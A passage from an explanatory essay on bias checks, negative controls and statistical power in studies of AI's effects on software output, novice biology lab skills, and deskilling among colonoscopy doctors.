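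Kreitmeir and Raschky ran two placebo tests, one that dated the ban a week early and one that used the working week before Good Friday in 2022, in case Italians work differently before Easter. Both gave small estimates that were mostly insignificant. If these tests were as precise as the main analysis, each had about a 44% chance of detecting a bias as large as the beginners' gain in output, and about a 92% chance of detecting one as large as the gain in accepted changes. Leaving out any one of the comparison countries did not change the main results.

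These calculations treat every user as separate evidence, but only one country banned ChatGPT. A strike or a long weekend in Italy could affect thousands of users at once, and the standard errors would not reflect it. GitHub's public records go back years, so researchers could repeat the eight-day comparison for every normal fortnight in 2021 and 2022 and see how often Italy diverged this much from its neighbours. Fowler and Hall ran a similar test using elections without shark attacks.

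Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasised a drop in software releases during the first two working days of the ban. The later version corrects for the number of outcomes and groups tested, and the gain in accepted changes among less experienced users remains significant.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in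 April 2026.

The order is a confounder, because it gave engineers a reason to use AI and a separate reason to submit more pull requests. They could have met the target by working longer or splitting their work into smaller pieces, even if AI had not helped. The doubling therefore doesn't measure the effect of AI.

He and colleagues instead measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with their colleagues' output. The result depends on the comparison:

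| Comparison | Gain in pull requests |
|---|---|
| The developer's own earlier months, with one adjustment for the period after the order | 42% |
| Colleagues in the same calendar month | 22% |
| Only colleagues who had not yet started using AI (two methods) | 14% and 18% |

Comparing colleagues in the same month removes any pressure that affected everyone equally. The last two estimates are not significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they attribute the company-wide surge in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They also estimate that the gain grows with use, reaching 46% at April 2026 levels of use. But they are cautious about the size of this growth because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code.

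The first two estimates may be too high because of how the studies record AI use. Any month without recorded use counts as a month without AI, even if the developer had adopted it earlier. Someone who spends most of a month on leave or in planning meetings will probably use little or no AI and submit few pull requests, so a tool with no effect would appear to raise output. Researchers could avoid this by counting developers as AI users in every month after they first use it.

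Before developers started using AI, their output was not rising relative to their colleagues'. This is evidence against an earlier trend, but it doesn't rule out that the keenest engineers began using AI and splitting their work into more pull requests at the same time. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which He and colleagues cite as evidence against splitting. However, AI can also make code longer, as Becker and colleagues warned when explaining why they measured time instead. Suppose a developer splits a 60-line change into two pull requests, and AI doubles the length of the code. Each pull request then has 60 lines, and the developer has submitted twice as many, although the software does no more.

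The timing is better evidence against splitting. Developers could have started splitting immediately, but the gain took about nine months to reach its full size. Longer hours also explain little, since additional working days account for at most a fifth of the increase.

Unfinished code would provide a useful negative control outcome. When developers first use AI, they usually have some code that they have written but not yet submitted. Researchers could identify this code by its commit dates and count the pull requests developers submit per 100 lines of it. AI didn't write this code, so it can't have changed its length, but developers who had started splitting work to meet the target would probably split this code too. Researchers would have to exclude any code that AI later edited and any pull requests that AI opened. The test would detect splitting but not extra effort.

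He and colleagues did run one placebo test that failed. To check whether output jumped when Anthropic released new Claude models, they added a fake release in August 2025, believing that no model launched that month. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from that of the general rise in AI use. However, Demirer and colleagues list a real release that month, Claude Opus 4.1, so the true effect at the fake date may not have been zero. Demirer and colleagues attribute a late-2025 rise in commits among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mainly to better models. A fake release in a month with no launch would be a good test of that conclusion.

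### Why releases are not a negative control

Demirer and colleagues also measured output at later stages of software production. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| Outcome | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
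| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Releases can't serve as a negative control outcome, because AI can affect them by helping developers write the code that goes into them. The 30% increase could therefore be AI's true effect on releases, and the gap between the two figures doesn't show that most of the increase in commits is false.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing and testing. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by *A* and human work stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

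[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the previous stage's output, and *σ* measures how easily that output can replace human work. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5, multiplying commits by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of commits would raise it by at most 26%, because people would still have to do the rest of the work.

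The two figures also describe different people. The analysis expresses each person's releases as a multiple of their earlier average, so it must leave out anyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. This leaves about 2,800 of the 17,300 people who adopted Claude Code. Developers who publish releases are probably more active than others, and AI raised commits less among active developers. Part of the drop from 180% to 30% may therefore come from the change in sample. Estimating the effect on commits for the same 2,800 people would show how much.

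Releases still matter for judging AI's value. Demirer and colleagues found that developers published more new apps on three of four major marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them.

For open-source projects, a valid negative control outcome would be the number of bugs that outside users report in versions released before the team adopted AI, because the tool cannot have put bugs in those versions. If the project had become busier because it was attracting more users, these reports would probably rise along with commits, so an increase around the time of adoption would be evidence of activity bias.

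The count should stop when the team publishes its next release, because users will then move to the new version. This still covers the first weeks after adoption, when activity bias is largest. Researchers would have to pool many projects, since half of those in the Cursor study had ever received fewer than about 32 issues. The test would also miss busy periods that start within the team, such as a rush before a deadline. The comparison with Docker detects those better, because teams may adopt Docker for the same deadlines.

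## Randomised trials of AI help in biology

A chatbot that helps beginners with laboratory work could speed up medical research but also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes why developers and governments want to measure that help. Developers have committed to risk thresholds that depend on evaluations, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report their evaluations.

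Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which test the model alone, often with exam-style questions. Models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. But a beginner may not be able to carry out a model's correct answer in a laboratory, so some developers and governments also run uplift studies, which compare people who have AI with people who don't.

In trials of AI help in biology, a bias that hides a real effect can do more damage than one that creates a false effect, because a trial that wrongly finds no uplift could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

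### Biases that survive randomisation

Randomly assigned groups can still become different after a trial starts for reasons other than AI's help. In METR's second developer trial, for example, some people abandoned tasks they had to do without AI. Eble, Boone and Elbourne note in *On minimizing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials in economics* that analyses of thousands of medical trials have linked particular practices to biased estimates.

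| Bias | Direction | Check | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the control group use AI anyway | Usually hides an effect | Log AI use in both groups | The logs cover private phones and evenings at home |
| Different kinds of people drop out of each group | Either | Among those who stay, compare scores from before anyone had access | The scores reflect whatever made people leave |
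| Scorers know who had AI | Towards what the scorers expect | Score blind | Scorers can't recognise AI's help in the work itself |
| Effort changes with expectations | Either | Compare the groups on a task AI cannot help with | Low morale would affect that task too |

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group's success rate would be 15%, and the measured gain would be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

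Dropout can bias a trial even if AI has no effect. Suppose each group has 100 people, 20 of whom would succeed. If 30 people who would have failed leave the control group and nobody leaves the AI group, 29% of the remaining controls succeed, compared with 20% of the AI group, so AI appears to do harm. Researchers can count everyone who leaves as a failure, which gives the correct 20% in both groups here. This method would give the wrong answer if the people who left were capable people who had found better jobs.

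*Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a randomised trial in Bangladesh, in which safe storage and chlorination of drinking water reduced diarrhoea among children by 36%. The figure came from the children's caregivers, who knew whether they had received the treatment and may have wanted to please the researchers. As negative controls, the researchers also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which cleaner drinking water should not prevent. Neither fell, which suggests that caregivers were not simply reporting less illness.

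However, caregivers may have understood that clean water was supposed to prevent diarrhoea but not ear infections. They could then have under-reported only diarrhoea, and the trial would have passed the test despite the bias.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate dropout with an observational study of diabetes and statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Statins prevent deaths from heart disease, so high-risk people who don't take them are more likely to die and leave the study. These people are also more likely to develop diabetes, so losing them could make statins appear to cause it. The researchers used stomach ulcers as a negative control outcome, because ulcers may share risk factors with diabetes but aren't affected by statins. They found no association between statins and ulcers.

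A control that suits one bias can be a poor choice for another. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) consider whether doctors look harder for diabetes in patients on statins. Ulcers are a weak control for this bias because doctors usually find them after patients report symptoms, while they often find diabetes through routine screening. Extra screening could therefore raise diabetes diagnoses without raising ulcer diagnoses.

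Núñez and Matthews also suggest measuring the main outcome before the treatment could have worked, as the flu researchers did. In an AI trial, that would be a score from before anyone had access to the AI. Answers from before the trial can also be used to test whether scorers are biased, since written plans often reveal a chatbot's style even with the names removed. Researchers could give scorers some of these earlier answers and label a random half as AI-assisted. AI cannot have improved them, so a difference in scores between the two halves would be evidence that scorers respond to the label.

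### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

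Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that use harmless materials but require skills similar to those needed to build a virus. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

| Outcome | Success rate with AI divided by rate without it | 95% interval |
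|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core task: growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is for growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (*p* = 0.059). After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

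### How well the trial handled each bias

The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's study devices, monitored those devices, and asked the group's members whether they had used AI during the trial. Of the 69 who answered, 4 said they had, none in more than a quarter of sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Even if those four and the seven who didn't answer had all used AI as much as the AI group did, a true gain of 10 points would still appear as about 8.5. This calculation relies on people admitting that they broke the rules, because the monitoring could not cover their own phones at home.

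AI models often gave participants wrong answers about which materials to request for the DNA task. A further check could be whether control participants made the same unusual mistakes more often than internet sources would explain. If they did, some of them had probably consulted a chatbot.

Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the control group left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis included them and counted their unfinished tasks as failures. Two of them in each group had already succeeded at growing cells. A second analysis excluded all 25 and found a significant advantage for AI on that task, 80% against 63% (*p* = 0.025). The second analysis is weaker evidence because it selects people by what they did after being assigned to a group, although the similar dropout makes a large bias less likely.

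Although equal numbers left each group, they may have left for different reasons, and the trial didn't test participants' skills before assigning them to groups. Researchers collected the "baseline" surveys in the fifth session, after participants had started work. Access to AI couldn't have affected their age or degree, but a week with or without a chatbot could have changed their confidence or their opinion of AI. The two groups reported similar confidence and similar opinions of AI.

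Blinding was the trial's greatest strength. Two couriers collected the samples, mixed those from both groups, and passed them to staff who didn't know whose they were. Instruments provided most of the measurements, so scorers had little room for judgement. The staff lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but being blinded, they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI. Between the second and last weeks, people without it became more confident that it would have helped them, while people with it became less sure that it did. The trial's estimate of AI's benefit would be too high if the control group became discouraged, and too low if they worked harder to make up for not having AI.

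AI help probably affects performance on the liquid-measuring task, so the task is a doubtful negative control outcome, even though it seems to depend on steady hands. A chatbot can explain the technique, and half the AI group had passed the task after about two days, compared with three days for half the control group.

A test of non-verbal reasoning is a better candidate for a negative control, because eight weeks of access to a chatbot should hardly affect a person's ability to complete visual patterns. Hong and colleagues gave the test to 127 people at the end of the trial to see whether AI helped some participants more than others, and did not describe it as a negative control. The average score was 114.4 with AI and 115.5 without it. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.4 to 3.2 points.

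People who reasoned better were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Based on that relationship, a 3.2-point advantage in reasoning would raise the AI group's odds of success by about 18%. Its actual odds were 79% higher, so such a difference can't explain most of the apparent benefit.

The test is less useful for detecting a loss of effort. Someone discouraged by weeks of failed experiments might still concentrate on a short puzzle. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* recommends that a control match the main outcome in both timing and causes, but a test in the final week provides little evidence of motivation in the fourth. Each week, researchers could instead assign a tedious task that AI cannot help with, such as sorting and labelling supplies.

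The two groups worked in separate spaces, which could also have biased the results. A faulty machine or contaminated surface in one space could have ruined much of one group's work and looked like an effect of AI. The confidence intervals would not reflect such a shared problem, as with Italy's ban on ChatGPT. An experienced technician could have served as a small placebo population by completing the same tasks in both spaces without AI. A difference between those results would suggest a problem with the equipment.

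### What the null result excludes

The interval for the main outcome rules out AI multiplying the success rate by more than 2.62. Measured in percentage points, it rules out a gain of more than 6.9. These limits lead to different conclusions about what people expected before the trial:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
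| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Largest effect the trial allows | | | 6.9 | 2.62 |

The trial's results rule out both predicted gains in percentage points, but neither predicted ratio. The tasks were much harder than expected, so even doubling the success rate would have added only about 7 points. The limit in points is useful for people this inexperienced working for eight weeks, because it means AI would enable at most about 70 more in every 1,000 to finish. A doubling could matter far more for more skilled people with a higher success rate.

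Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. By the Bayesian calculation in the first section, a reader who considered no effect and a doubling equally likely before the trial would be only about 60% sure of no effect after it.

The result also applies to old models. Participants mainly used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 series, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and developers have since released much stronger models. Because wrong answers from the models held people back on the DNA task, better models could change the result even if users were no more skilled. People may also have become better at using AI.

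Within the AI group, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. But struggling people may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The estimate's interval is also wide enough to include odds of success 2.7 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use.

### Description or hypothesis tests

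A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory led its researchers to doubt that statistical tests suit this subject at all. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to complete a three-day procedure using harmless materials. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

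Staff also offered help to anyone who was stuck, and they could see who had AI. Helping struggling participants would usually shrink the difference between the groups. Staff who expected AI to work could also have enlarged it by giving the AI group better help. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn readers not to take the control group's success rate at face value.

They argue that people vary too much, and uplift is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They think regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, so researchers should record in detail what people do and where they go wrong. In early sessions, for example, the chatbot repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. A pass rate would not have revealed that problem. Records of such problems could also help developers decide where to place safeguards.

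*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. Its 33 guidelines call for defined comparisons, effect sizes with confidence intervals and enough participants to detect the effect of interest. It sets the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, and warns that control participants may use AI and that models may change during a trial.

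Detailed records can explain a difference between two groups, but they can't establish that AI caused it. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the size of the AI group on how likely an attacker is to give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, they would recruit at least 100 people, to see successes that occur about 1% of the time. With 100 people, there is a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success. Without a control group, nobody would know whether the person who succeeded needed AI.

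The guidelines' strict threshold protects against false claims that AI helps, but makes it easier to miss a real danger. It also requires larger trials. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 90% power would take about 350 people per group with the one-sided 5% test that Hong and colleagues used, and about 680 with a two-sided test at 0.005. An equivalence test would suit a claim of safety better.

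Hong and colleagues' trial combined the two approaches by recording how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group had reached that step. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Some early steps also required only starting a task or requesting materials, correct or not, so AI may have made people bolder without making them more capable. The records show where AI stopped helping on the DNA task. The AI group made its first requests sooner than the control group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

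### What experts and reporting standards ask for

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, six of them on biology. Three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. The experts said that a randomised trial needs a stable treatment and a clear comparison, but AI products change every few months.

Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it is meant to measure, internal validity is whether it correctly identifies cause and effect among its own participants, and external validity is whether the result applies elsewhere. Internal validity is threatened when control participants pick up AI's advice from others, or when people's effort changes with their expectations. Paskov and colleagues judged the usual remedies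 for both problems inadequate in AI studies.

They rated changes to the model during a study as the problem most specific to AI. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out, which is realistic but makes it harder to tell which models the result applies to. Using the same versions throughout would solve that, but the models tested would be even older by the time of publication.

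The choice of control group affects construct validity. Hong and colleagues compared AI with an internet from which they had removed AI, including search-page summaries. That comparison measures what AI adds in total. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may instead need to know what it adds to the models people already have, in which case the control group should have those models.

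McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks, but in an appendix they give provisional advice on uplift studies. They ask researchers to report how they chose the task and recruited participants, what effects the study had the power to detect, what AI training participants had, and which models and safeguards were in use. Researchers should also describe how they tried to prevent control participants from using AI, and any notable cases where control participants used it anyway. Their advice does not mention negative controls. Bots and colleagues recommend that anyone using a negative control should state the suspected bias and its expected direction beforehand, which would be especially useful where a bias towards zero could be mistaken for evidence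 of safety.

STREAM uses "falsification" in a different sense. Its falsification conditions are the results that would have led a developer to assign a higher level of risk, and developers are meant to report them and say whether they registered them in advance. Such a condition would have made the laboratory trial easier to interpret. If a developer had said beforehand that doubling the success rate would be unacceptable, an interval reaching 2.62 would clearly be too wide to show that the models were safe.

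## Colonoscopy and the claim that AI erodes skill

The biology trials measured what beginners can do with AI. Experts face a different risk, called deskilling, in which relying on AI makes them worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. During the examination, AI systems draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth.

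Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

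In the three months before the AI system arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) presents this as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities.

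If using AI erodes doctors' skill, trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Doctors in the control groups may have done worse than usual because they had grown used to AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

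### What else changed that winter

The Polish study has no group of doctors who never got AI, so its estimate depends on the assumption that detection would have stayed at 28.4% without AI. This is a stronger assumption than parallel trends. At the ticket firm, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 3 extra tickets a week to the assistant, although non-users improved by 2.

On 1 January 2022, soon after the centres introduced AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed them to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 diagnostic colonoscopies before AI and 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have left doctors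 tired or short of time.

But these figures leave out screening examinations, which were suspended, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the suspension could be a confounder but don't report total workload.

The patient totals from before AI are also oddly similar across the four centres, at 197, 198, 199 and 201. After AI was introduced, the centres each contributed between 110 and 192 patients examined without it. Even if the centres were equally busy, chance would produce totals as close as the earlier ones less than 1% of the time. A limit of about 200 records per centre would explain them, but the paper mentions no limit and describes the sample as all eligible examinations. If there was a limit, part of the apparent increase in workload is not real.

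The waiting-list patients may also have had fewer adenomas. In Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), Johan Hulleman, who studies human reliance on AI, suggests that patients' ages could help explain the fall in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 and over and 14.8% of younger ones. For this difference to explain the whole fall, the share aged 60 and over would have had to drop by 29 percentage points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, so the actual drop was probably far smaller. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection.

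Patient characteristics missing from the records are harder to rule out as a cause of the fall. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. If waiting-list patients account for the whole increase in numbers, they made up 42% of the later patients, and their detection rate would have had to be about 14%, half the earlier rate, to explain the entire fall. That is a big difference, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

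Zhou also finds it unclear whether the random dates determined which later patients were examined without AI. Staff who knew the schedule might have booked certain patients for AI days. The researchers could check this by comparing patients on the two kinds of day, but their table of patient characteristics covers only those examined without AI.

Results from the days when doctors used AI give some support to the explanation that the patients changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4% without AI. Deskilling could explain this only if doctors had become worse with AI than they used to be without it. A change in patients would lower detection with or without AI. However, the 95% interval for this difference runs from 7.5 points lower to 1.4 points higher, so it could be due to chance.

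### Tests that could separate the explanations

Budzyń and colleagues reported several measures that could serve as negative control outcomes, although they did not present them that way.

| Test | What it assumes | Result in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo date before AI arrived | Any drift in detection had already begun | Not reported |
| Centres that never got AI | They took on similar waiting-list patients when screening stopped | Not reported |
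| Share of patients with a well-cleaned bowel | AI can't affect it, but a change in patients or clinic routines would | 96.6% before, 96.8% after |
| Share of examinations that did not reach the end of the bowel | AI doesn't help doctors steer, but haste or tiredness would hinder them | 0.5% before, 1.2% after |
| Advanced adenomas per patient | Doctors rarely miss these even when less attentive, but a change in patients would alter the number | 0.062 before, 0.063 after |

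A comparison with Polish centres that did not use AI could reveal the effect of suspending screening, because the suspension was national. If detection also fell by 6 points at those centres, deskilling would be an unlikely explanation. A placebo date could not reveal the effect, because the suspension happened after AI arrived.

Bowel cleaning is the most precise measure in the paper, but it has little to do with whether doctors were rushed. Incomplete examinations are more relevant but very rare, with 4 before AI and 8 afterwards.

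The number of advanced adenomas did not fall, which is some evidence against a change in patients. But a 21% fall, matching the fall in overall detection, would have been only 0.013 per patient, which is less than the 95% interval's margin of 0.03 in either direction. Another result is some evidence for a change in patients. Less attentive doctors should usually find fewer adenomas in patients who have several, yet the average among patients with at least one detected was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. This result is also imprecise, and missing some patients' only adenoma would push the average up.

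Zhou criticises the lack of data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter inspections could explain the fall, but they would not show whether AI was the cause, since doctors might hurry because they had more patients or because they had come to trust the AI. The time taken to reach the end of the bowel would be a better negative control outcome, since AI doesn't help with steering.

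Hulleman points out that nobody knows how many growths the patients really had. If the centres kept recordings, other doctors could review a random sample from both periods, without knowing which period each recording came from, and count the visible growths that the original doctor missed. A rise in the share missed would be much better evidence of lost skill, because it depends less on how many growths the patients had. But reviewers could not count growths that never came into view.

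### Too few patients, doctors and centres

Budzyń and colleagues kept the study short to limit other changes over time, and they argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. Hulleman and Osmani both point out that this also makes rapid deskilling less plausible. A change in habits could happen faster than a loss of skill. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told NPR that doctors may be subconsciously waiting for the box to appear.

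The short period also leaves too little data for a useful placebo date. Splitting the 795 earlier patients in half gives about 400 on each side. With a detection rate of 28.4%, the standard error of the difference between the halves is

√(0.284 × 0.716 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

This test would miss a 6-point difference between the halves 53% of the time. A steady drift would be even harder to find, because the midpoints of the halves are about six weeks apart, compared with about three months for the main periods. A drift that produced the whole 6-point fall would change the detection rate by only about 3 points between the halves, and the test would have about a 16% chance of finding it.

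An equivalence test would not help, because even if detection were identical in the two halves, the test could rule out only differences larger than 5.2 points between them. That corresponds to a drift of more than 10 points between the main periods.

Adding comparison centres would remove more kinds of bias but also add chance error. If the centres without AI had as many patients as the four centres with it, the standard error of the main estimate would rise from 2.3 to 3.2 points. The study would then have only a 47% chance of detecting a true 6-point loss of skill, so it would need many more comparison patients.

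These calculations treat every patient as independent, but patients of the same doctor or centre are affected by the same changes. The paper's main regression allows each doctor a different usual detection rate. It doesn't allow for one doctor getting worse for reasons of their own, or for one centre receiving different patients. The paper's figures imply these changes at each centre:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
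|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

If each centre counts as one observation, the average fall is 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 14.2 to a rise of 1.6. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of more ordinary results to follow unusually high ones. This could explain why rates fell most at those centres, but not why they fell at all four, since unusually low rates should tend to rise.

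The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five women and 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's interval includes zero. Individual doctors' results are too noisy to show why, since the change for a doctor with the average number of patients would have a standard error of about 10 points. A gastroenterologist quoted by The Hospitalist said that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset.

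Two years of records from before AI would help with both problems by showing how much detection rates at these centres usually change from one quarter to the next. If falls of 6 points were common, the fall after AI arrived would need no special explanation.

### Replies and later studies

In December 2025 the journal published several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that when AI takes over one task, doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this need not be harmful. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They called for trials to establish whether the effect is real, with careful attention to control conditions and changes over time. They did not discuss workload in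 their reply.

Mori also worked on a larger Norwegian study that found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

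If patients are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in the experienced doctors' detection rate runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7, which excludes a 6-point fall. But AI had not raised these doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that deskilling could be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If skill recovers gradually, the Norwegian doctors' detection rate should have been lowest just after they lost AI. The researchers could check this in their data.

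The Norwegian study also lacks an unexposed group, which matters most for its seven inexperienced doctors. Their detection rate was 31.9% before AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the change was not significant after adjustment. The two phases were about 17 months apart on average, long enough that improvement from ordinary practice could hide a loss caused by AI.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design because its doctors kept working both with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, but ordinary learning over three years could have offset a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

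The Japanese results also contain an accidental negative control outcome. Each group had 2,356 patients, matched on recorded characteristics, but doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. If so, matching did not make the groups comparable. That doesn't directly undermine the trend in the rooms without AI, but the trend could be misleading if the mix of patients sent there changed over the three years.

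Reviews from autumn 2026 treat deskilling in medicine as unproven. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one, and lists time trends, changes in patients and the season as possible explanations for its result. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy research inconsistent.

Some evidence cited for deskilling, such as the studies of students, is about people failing to learn a skill rather than losing one they already have. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better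 on quality measures, but it included only six doctors and did not randomise them.

The University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy Training With or Without Artificial Intelligence Among Endoscopy Residents* may provide randomised evidence on trainees. The trial began in February 2026, and its main outcome is the share of adenomas that trainees miss, which depends less on the mix of patients than the detection rate does. But the planned enrolment is only ten trainees. If their miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two groups of five would have a standard error of about 6 points, however many patients they examined. The trainees later switch groups, which should reduce this error.

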